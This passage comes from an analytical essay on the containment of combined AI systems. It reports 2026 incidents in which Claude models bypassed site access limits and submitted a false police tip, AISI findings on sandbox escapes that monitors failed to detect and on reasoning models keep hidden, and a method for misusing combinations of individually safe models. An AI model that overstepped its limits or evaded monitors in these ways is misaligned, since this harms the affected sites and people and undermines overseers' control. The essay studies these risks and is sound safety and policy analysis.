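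A combined system would have the most control where events are predictable, feedback is quick and the means to act are already in place. Software meets all three conditions today. Laboratories and simple handling of objects meet them in part, while elections, wars and the weather do not. The ratings below are judgements rather than measurements.

| Domain | Predictability | Speed of feedback | Existing actuators |
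|---|---|---|---|
| Software | High when the code is known | Seconds to hours | Code, accounts, computers |
| Financial markets | Low beyond what prices already reflect | Seconds for a trade, years for an investment | Trading and payment accounts |
| Individual people | Fair for habits, poor for unusual choices | Minutes to months | Messages, payments, instructions |
| Laboratory work | Fair for known procedures, poor for new biology | Minutes to months | Automated laboratories, robot arms |
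| Handling objects | High over a few seconds | Seconds | Robot arms, still slow under general-purpose models |
| Road traffic | High over a few seconds, lower over minutes | Fractions of a second | Specialised self-driving cars |
| Elections and wars | Low beyond a few months | Days to years | Messages, money, people who cooperate |
| Weather | Good for days, poor beyond a few weeks | Hours to days | Almost none |

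## Why might a combined system be harder to contain?

People can live with powerful machines as long as they can stop them. Premise 5 is that a combined system would be hard to stop or keep within limits. Premise 4 is that today's safety depends partly on machines being separate and having people between them. Stock markets are a good place to test both premises, because fast, narrow programs from competing firms have traded there for years.

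### Too fast for the operator

Suppose a system takes ten actions a second and its operator needs a minute to notice a fault and stop it. The system will have taken 600 actions by then. Roughly,

harm = actions per second × seconds until the stop × harm per action.

The time an operator takes to stop a fault matters as much as the speed of the machine. At ten actions per second, a fault that starts when nobody is watching and lasts eight hours produces 288,000 actions. It also matters whether the actions can be undone, since 600 draft letters are easy to delete, while 600 payments to a thief may be impossible to recover.

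One remedy is to have a person approve each action before the system takes it. A slow reviewer then does no damage, because the system has to wait. But if the system takes ten actions a second and each check takes 30 seconds, reviewing every action would keep 300 people busy around the clock. Checking one action in a thousand would take up less than a third of one person's time, but this would only work if something reliably picked out the actions that need checking.

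On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The regulators' official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, begins with a fund that used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to an index of large US companies. The program sold at a pace equal to 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another, which raised trading volume and made the first program sell even faster. The contracts' price stopped falling only after the exchange's software paused trading in them for five seconds. Researchers still argue about how much each participant contributed.

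A crash that takes minutes leaves people some time to react, but some price moves leave almost none. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) found 18,520 cases between 2006 and 2011 in which a share price moved by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, with at least ten successive changes in the same direction. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need about a second to notice a danger and act.

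The distribution of event sizes also changed at about that point. The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, a regular pattern, common in slower markets, in which large moves are rarer than small ones. The pattern broke down when the researchers included shorter events. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the version they published a year later, concludes that speeding up a market can create "a new behavioural regime" as people lose the ability to intervene.

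They attribute this to crowding. In their model, each trader looks at the last *m* price moves and chooses among strategies. There are 2^(*m*+1) strategies in total. A program that has to act within milliseconds can't use much history, so *m* is small. With *m* = 3 there are 16 strategies, so 1,000 traders average more than 60 per strategy. With *m* = 12 there are 8,192, and most have no users. Traders who crowd into the same strategies buy and sell together, so price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders. Without crowding, price swings grow with the square root of the number of traders, so doubling that number makes the swings only about 41% larger.

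General-purpose agents can use far more information than these programs, so their behavior should vary more. But thousands of copies of one model might still react to the same news in the same way. Johnson and colleagues suggest adding traders whose strategies oppose the popular ones. In their model, this shrinks the extreme moves about tenfold. A company that runs many AI agents could similarly use several different models, though it would have to maintain them all.

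Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, are less sure that machines are to blame. They studied 100 heavily traded US shares and found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The largest jumps tended to come when there was little trading, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened beforehand. Both facts point to a brief shortage of offers to trade, which a person can cause as easily as a program by cancelling an order. Machines may therefore not be the cause of many of these events, but what matters for containment is that people still can't step in while one is happening.

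The programs behind the crash of 6 May 2010 were separate, and none had general intelligence. They also had no common goal, so the market didn't meet the definition of a combined system. The crash is good evidence that connected machines can fail in ways that none of them would alone. It is also evidence against the idea that the danger begins when someone merges abilities into one system. Premise 4 needs a correction too, because the programs' separation didn't prevent the crash. The time people took to trade gave older markets some protection, whether or not those people were careful.

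An automatic brake can be as fast as the system it stops, as the five-second pause shows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan to use AI for part of the oversight of sufficiently powerful systems, rather than rely purely on people. Anthropic describes a working example in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A program monitors for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

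Such a brake uses computing time and raises false alarms. A system that takes ten actions a second takes 864,000 a day. A brake that wrongly stops one in a thousand would interrupt the work 864 times a day, and the system's owner would be tempted to loosen it.

### How safe parts can make an unsafe whole

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly melted in 1979. He thought two properties make a system prone to them. One is complexity, meaning parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't intend and the operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning each step quickly triggers the next, with no room to pause or try something else.

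A university is complex but loosely coupled, so unexpected things happen often, but there is usually time to deal with them. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that in such a system several small faults will eventually combine into an accident, even if the parts and the staff are good. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

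At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a control room light suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators came to believe that the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, which made the accident worse.

Perrow's theory is hard to test because it doesn't predict how often such accidents should happen. Air traffic control and aircraft carriers are also complex and tightly coupled, but researchers found that they can run for years with few serious accidents. Their staff train constantly and have the authority to stop an operation that looks wrong. The theory is more useful for deciding what to look for in a system than for forecasting accidents.

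Suppose the program that forecasts demand for the logistics company with 600 lorries wrongly predicts that a small town will need ten times its usual amount of insulin. When the programs are separate, a buyer sees this figure before ordering anything and will probably question it. In the combined system, the same figure becomes an order, a route and a set of loading instructions within seconds, and other towns may run short. The forecasting program is no worse than before, but the company has removed a pause in which somebody could have caught the error.

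Connecting the programs with ordinary software would remove the same pause as merging them into one model. A single model might do better, since it could compare the forecast with the town's past orders. But it is harder for an engineer to put a check between two abilities stored in the same weights than between two separate programs.

Besides misuse, misalignment and mistakes, Shah and colleagues list structural risks, which arise among several people, organisations or AI systems. By their definition, changing "one system's safety controls" would not have been enough to prevent such a harm. If the danger comes from several components, safeguards on one of them will fail. Shah and colleagues leave these risks outside their plan because each tends to need its own solution and often new norms or institutions. Their definition identifies a limit on what one developer can do, but it doesn't establish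 how large the danger is.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can misuse AI models together even when each model is safe by itself. This is direct evidence of the gap for misuse. It also complicates premise 4, which treats the person who connects two machines as a safeguard, because that person is sometimes the threat.

Even a thorough test of each model can miss a change in how a group of them behaves. Developers could also test combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty models make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and every new release adds more. Developers will have to choose which combinations to test, and they can't test a competitor's model before its release.

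### A limit as an obstacle

A system that can plan might look for a way around a limit simply because the limit keeps it from completing its assigned task, which a crane at its weight limit would not do.

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes what its Claude models did on real websites. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that was meant to require a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits in the tool they used to fetch web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

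Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of these cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Persistence doesn't require a wish to escape or a hidden goal. Developers train agents to finish difficult tasks, since an agent that gives up at the first error message is of little use. An agent trained this way may treat a deliberate restriction much like a technical fault and look for a way around it.

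The best-known case was on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police criticised the company for the delay.

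The false tip did little harm, but it is worrying that the people affected didn't hear of this single action for 81 days. In that time, a system taking ten actions a second would take about 70 million. Claude did not act on that scale, but the minute an operator needs to press a button may be the smallest part of the time it takes to contain a fault.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than some cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier. Anthropic judged that even in those incidents, Claude kept to the exercise it had been set, acted as a single copy and never tried to conceal evidence, and that in some cases it tried to stop the task. However, when Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic is judging its own product, but it has released that record so that others can check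 its analysis.

Anthropic responded mainly by restricting access. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. It is also changing how it trains its models. Restricting access is the most direct answer to a system that plans, because the system can't carry out even a good plan without a connection. It also helps against fast systems by making each action less harmful.

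Containing AI agents can take a lot of work and limit what they can be used for. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most testing at the end of September, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run. These changes took the work of several teams. AISI had connected the agents to the internet because real attackers would have the same tools, so stricter limits may make the tests less realistic. For agents sold to book travel or fix websites, cutting the connection would remove most of what they can do.

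### What a monitor can see

If a system keeps its access, someone or something has to monitor how it uses that access. Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can check both what the model writes and what it does. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

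According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

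In another test, researchers told models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate for a newer, unnamed model was 32%.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The test used a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The result shows that a recent model can sometimes escape undetected when someone asks it to and the barrier is weak, but not that it would try this unprompted.

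Developers can use several layers of defence, so that one layer catches what another misses. Shah and colleagues recommend training the model to behave well and treating it as an untrusted insider, with limited permissions and constant monitoring. If one monitor checks a model's reasoning, another checks its actions, and each independently catches 80% of harmful acts, together they miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

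The same arithmetic shows why combining abilities could be a particular problem. If the model gets better at working without written reasoning, so that the first monitor catches only 40%, the pair misses 12%, up from 4%. If it instead gets better at making harmful actions look ordinary, so that only the second monitor drops to 40%, the pair also misses 12%. If both happen, the pair misses 36%. That increase of 32 percentage points is twice the sum of the two separate increases, so these abilities are complementary in the same way as strength and speed were for the balanced rod.

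These figures are invented, and AISI measured the abilities in separate tests, so nobody has shown that a real model's abilities multiply in this way. It is also optimistic to assume that monitors fail independently, because two built on the same model may share a blind spot, in which case the second adds little. Extra layers use computing time, produce their own false alarms and, as Perrow warned about safety devices, make the whole system more complex.

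It is also unclear how good the monitors are to begin with. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring methods as new and their limits as poorly understood. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

How close any of this comes to a real loss of control is disputed. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published early that year, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. The incidents and measurements from later in 2026 strengthen this finding about tests more than they weaken the judgment that systems lacked the capabilities. The models got past weak barriers,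 and people restored the limits afterwards. No reported case involved a system that people tried and failed to shut down.

### Switching it off

Merging abilities could make containment easier in one respect, because a company can shut down a single model in its own data centre by cutting the power. This works even when every monitor has failed, provided that somebody knows there is a problem and the system isn't also running elsewhere. Similarly, in 2010 the futures exchange could pause trading in the contracts the fund was selling because every order for them passed through its computers. By contrast, agents spread over 40 companies have no single switch, and each company may have good reasons to leave its own agents on.

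Shutdown is less useful against fast systems, because the 600 actions have already happened by the time the operator reaches the switch. It can also cause harm. A five-second trading pause costs very little, but the 10 cm rod falls if someone switches off its controller. A self-driving car on a motorway has to stop somewhere safe before anyone turns off its computer.

The logistics company is in a similar position. If it has kept its 20 dispatchers in practice, it can switch off the AI system and replan all 600 routes by hand in about an hour. If it has dismissed them to save their wages, switching off the system would cut off medicine to every town the company serves, so the managers may leave the system running even when it is faulty.

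## Could the abilities be kept apart on purpose?

Developers and governments could try to keep the abilities apart by building AI systems that each lack an ability the others have. A bank does something similar when it gives the two keys to a safe to different employees, so that neither can open it alone. The bank's rule fails if the employees cooperate or if a thief gets both keys. Separating AI abilities could likewise fail if the systems work together or if someone who would misuse them gets access to several at once.

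### Limits on computing, liability and licences

Aguirre, who wants to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, would start by limiting computing power because it is easier to count than intelligence. It is usually counted in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. Companies would report any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the speed of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Hard caps would be 100 times higher, at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ a second. The cap on the total is meant to limit how capable a system can become, and the cap on speed how fast it can operate.

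Aguirre would count toward the cap all the computing behind an output, including the training of every model that contributed to it. Suppose three models each took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Each is below the cap, but a system that uses all three to produce one answer has a total of 1.2 × 10²⁷ and exceeds it. A developer couldn't avoid the cap by splitting a large model into smaller connected ones. The count stops wherever a person has significantly changed what one model passes to the next, so companies would have a reason to keep people between their models.

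Governments could enforce the caps through the chips, since only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones. A chip could be designed to run only with regularly renewed permission, or to connect only to other chips on an approved list. Governments could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

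Aguirre accepts, though, that computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A small specialist system can be very good at one thing. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. Training methods also improve, and Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ in about two and a half years, and regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

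The next measure is strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful, as the keeper of a wild animal does. In the US, an accident victim normally has to show that somebody else was at fault. Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, and would let a victim claim the full amount from any company responsible, which helps when several firms supplied the parts. A developer could return to the ordinary rules by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used little computing.

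Suppose an autonomous system would earn a company £10 million a year more than a passive one, but has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people £2 billion. The expected harm is £20 million a year. If victims can prove fault only one time in ten, the company expects to pay £2 million and releases the system. Under strict liability, where victims don't have to prove fault, it expects to pay the full £20 million, so it doesn't release the system. But a company worth only £500 million can't pay more than £500 million, so its expected cost is at most £5 million and it releases the system. Liability therefore works worst for the largest accidents. Aguirre agrees that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks in the long run, and proposes licences as well.

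| Tier | System | Required before training | Required before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Possibly a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
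| 4 | Above either computing cap | Banned | Banned |

In Tiers 0 to 3, Aguirre treats the combination itself as the source of danger, which is unusually close to the argument about combined abilities. But he thinks an expert system for virology should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, because some abilities are dangerous enough on their own.

The proposal dates from March 2025, and companies have probably since built some of the systems it was meant to restrict. Aguirre counts a system as strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks without much supervision, or if somebody could easily make it do so. By that definition, GPT-6 Astra, which solves expert-level physics problems and can move objects with a robot arm, probably belongs in tier 3. Governments that adopted the tiers now would have to restrict products people already use, which is much harder than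 stopping companies from building them. Legislation could also take years, since the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law.

### Leaving dangerous skills out

Developers could also keep abilities apart by limiting what a system learns. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goals it pursues, and ways to act on the world. They think removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A narrow system's intelligence is too limited. For example, a program that finds cancer in medical images is unlikely to know enough about computers or people to escape human control.

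It is hard to make narrow systems that are also very good. Bengio and colleagues suggest first building a general system that answers questions but has no goals, which they call Scientist AI. One part would propose explanations for what scientists have observed, and another would use those explanations to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Scientist AI could then generate training examples in a single field for a narrow system. If developers chose a field that doesn't involve persuasion or hacking, the narrow system could be superhuman at its job and still lack the skills it would need to escape.

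How well this works will depend on the field. A system that predicts the properties of crystals doesn't need to be persuasive, but one that repairs insecure software needs knowledge of how attackers break in. Training one skill can also improve others that developers didn't expect it to affect, as when practice on strings of letters made a model better at a number game. Somebody would still have to test the narrow system for the skills its makers tried to leave out.

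The general system would contain all the knowledge that the narrow ones lack, so its safety depends on its having no goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could supply goals. A simple program could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do next to reach a goal, and carry out each answer. They propose having another copy of the system estimate the chance that a question or answer will lead to harm, and block it if the chance is too high. They add that technical measures can't remove these risks without laws and treaties.

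Bengio and colleagues also warn that narrow systems with complementary skills might collude if they are agents that try to preserve themselves. For example, a system that can hack might work with one that can persuade. They might do this without being programmed to, because cooperating helped each of them reach its goal. Bengio and colleagues add that a narrow system might find a way to create a more capable version of itself. They consider AI with no agency the safest kind.

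Collusion seems unlikely for a program that only reads medical images, because it has no goals and no other agents to communicate with. It is more plausible in a market where agents find and hire one another through shared protocols, because developers who put the skills in separate agents would also have given those agents a way to combine them.

### Would specialists win anyway?

Separation would be much easier if companies preferred narrow systems for their own reasons. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that specialised systems will perform better, and that the same AI should not handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

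They rely partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem, because the assumptions that help a method on some problems fail on others. They also point to negative transfer, in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same weights. They think markets will abandon systems that cost too much or make too many mistakes in the field where people use them.

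The theorem is weaker support than it sounds because it covers every possible problem, including countless meaningless ones, whereas the problems people care about have a lot in common. For example, someone who learns statistics for biology can use it in economics. Bengio and colleagues say the leading models are generalists because learning about many fields lets a model reason by analogy between them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, so the disagreement is about how often they do.

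As of 2026, specialist systems are still ahead in fast physical tasks, such as table tennis and driving. But general-purpose models produced the year's best results in mathematics and physics, and Astra could control a robot arm without special training. In protein design, language models did well by operating specialist programs such as Rosetta. A general-purpose model that calls specialist systems when it needs them now looks more promising than either alone.

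Even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right about performance, their kind of specialisation wouldn't keep abilities apart. They count it as specialisation when a large model sends different questions to different parts of its weights, but the user still gets every ability from one system. They also recommend connecting specialists into larger systems where the work requires it. The "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in their title is an AI that can learn to beat people at any task people can do, and they would judge it by how fast it learns. Aguirre counts the ability to learn new tasks as part of generality, so such a system would be among those the strictest rules are meant to cover.

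The writer Gwern Branwen predicts the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay about whether people could stay safe by using AI only for advice. Branwen thinks competition will push them to let it act. This pressure grows as AI gets faster, because human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a machine takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person would save a tenth of the time. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 1.9 minutes, and removing the person would save more than half of that.

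Branwen also argues that agents learn better than tools. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human Go games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that those games didn't contain. A dataset of random robot arm movements might not include one successful grip, but an agent can see what almost worked and try again. An agent can also choose only to give advice, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

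This last argument depends on the agent learning when to leave things alone. The Claude models that worked around restrictions on real websites had not learned this well enough. The argument is also only about performance. A company that has to pay for accidents may prefer a slightly worse system that can't cause them, and Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the spread of agents. Also, not every kind of learning requires action, since language models get much of their knowledge from predicting existing text.

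So far, though, companies have mostly moved in the direction Branwen expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that agents make business sense and users want them. People remain in many of these systems, but they can provide less oversight than their presence suggests. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that an officer who supervises a fast military system may end up just clicking "accept, accept, accept". They think insisting on real approval for the most serious engagements may matter more than having a person approve every small one.

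### What should the rules measure?

Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to watch for three capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and AI research with no human involvement. They advise against waiting for a general threshold such as "artificial general intelligence", because AI abilities are so uneven that a system could threaten national security while still being unable to fold clothes.

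Testing each ability separately is more practical than trying to measure generality, because testers can write an exam in a specific subject such as virology. But it can miss combinations. Suppose an attack on a company has two stages, tricking an employee into revealing a password and then using it to take over the network. A model that succeeds at each stage 30% of the time completes the whole attack 9% of the time. A later model that succeeds at each stage 60% of the time completes it 36% of the time. A rule that applies only when a model reaches 70% on either skill would cover neither model, even though the later one is four times as likely to complete the attack.

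Regulators could avoid this by testing whole tasks, such as breaking into a realistic company by any means. Testers then don't need to decide in advance which skills matter or how they interact. The third capability on the list by Hendrycks and colleagues, AI research without people, is already a whole task, since it requires programming, choosing experiments and recovering from mistakes over a long period.

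Existing frameworks mix separate and combined assessment of abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, set separate thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published three months later, named four risks for developers of the most capable models to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A developer could assess hacking and manipulation separately, but a model would need several abilities at once to cause loss of control, so a serious assessment of that risk has to consider them together.

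In the US, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that companies should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Congress is also considering its own rules, including a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft includes a voluntary federal programme for testing models and would override some state laws on AI development for three years. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that six members of the House introduced the draft's core rules for the most advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026.

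If the law mainly requires companies to publish a framework and follow it, its effect depends heavily on what they put in the framework. A company that lists hacking and persuasion separately could fully obey such a law without ever testing them together. Legislators could close this gap fairly easily by requiring some tests of whole tasks, using the tools that customers will have.

### What separation would cost, and how users could undo it

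Some of the benefits of AI come from the same combinations that cause concern. The Virtual Lab's new nanobodies came from language models that used three specialist programs, and Claude needed planning, measurement and a robot arm to make its gel. Narrowness can also make a system less safe. Aguirre points out that a self-driving car needs broad knowledge of the world to be reliable enough, even though driving looks like a narrow task. For example, a car that has no knowledge of Halloween may not expect children in costumes to run into the road.

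Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive and that this is a real loss. But he argues that people can build more powerful systems later, once they know how to do it safely, and that almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits. "Almost everyone" is a slight overstatement, because about 60 million people die each year, so roughly 7% of those now alive would die during a ten-year delay. The delay may still be justified if it avoids a catastrophe, but that depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

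There are compromises between one system that does everything and many that each do one thing. Aguirre suggests spending half of a fixed computing budget on general training and half on a narrow range of tasks. The result might be superhuman in its field and have roughly human common sense elsewhere. If the field were driving, such a system would probably drive better than one trained only to drive, but it would also know more about persuasion.

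Even if developers keep the abilities separate, users may combine them. Jones and colleagues studied how an attacker can misuse models that are each safe alone. The attacker gives the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a powerful, well-behaved model, and the easy but plainly harmful parts to a weaker model without safeguards. The weaker model can also write the innocent-looking questions for the powerful one. In their experiments, such pairs produced hacking scripts and manipulative posts much more often than either model did alone.

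The company that runs the powerful model would see only a series of reasonable requests. To recognise the attack, it might need to know what the same person was asking another company's model, and sharing that information would raise privacy problems. If the weak model runs on the attacker's own computer, there may be no second company to ask.

Hendrycks and colleagues would make it harder to recombine abilities by controlling who can use the most dangerous ones. A company could check a customer's identity and research needs before allowing access to advanced virology skills, much as laboratories do before they supply hazardous materials. This separates abilities by user instead of by system, so an approved vaccine researcher could still use them all together. The approach fails if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then remove the safeguards or train the missing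 skill back in, and the developer can't take the weights back.

Separation therefore works best where combining two abilities requires something scarce, such as a laboratory, a licence or ten thousand advanced chips. It is least reliable where one system produces text that another can read. The logistics company could buy its forecasting and dispatch programs from different suppliers and forbid anyone to connect them, but an employee who had to copy figures between them would probably ask an AI system to do it eventually, which would connect the two programs.
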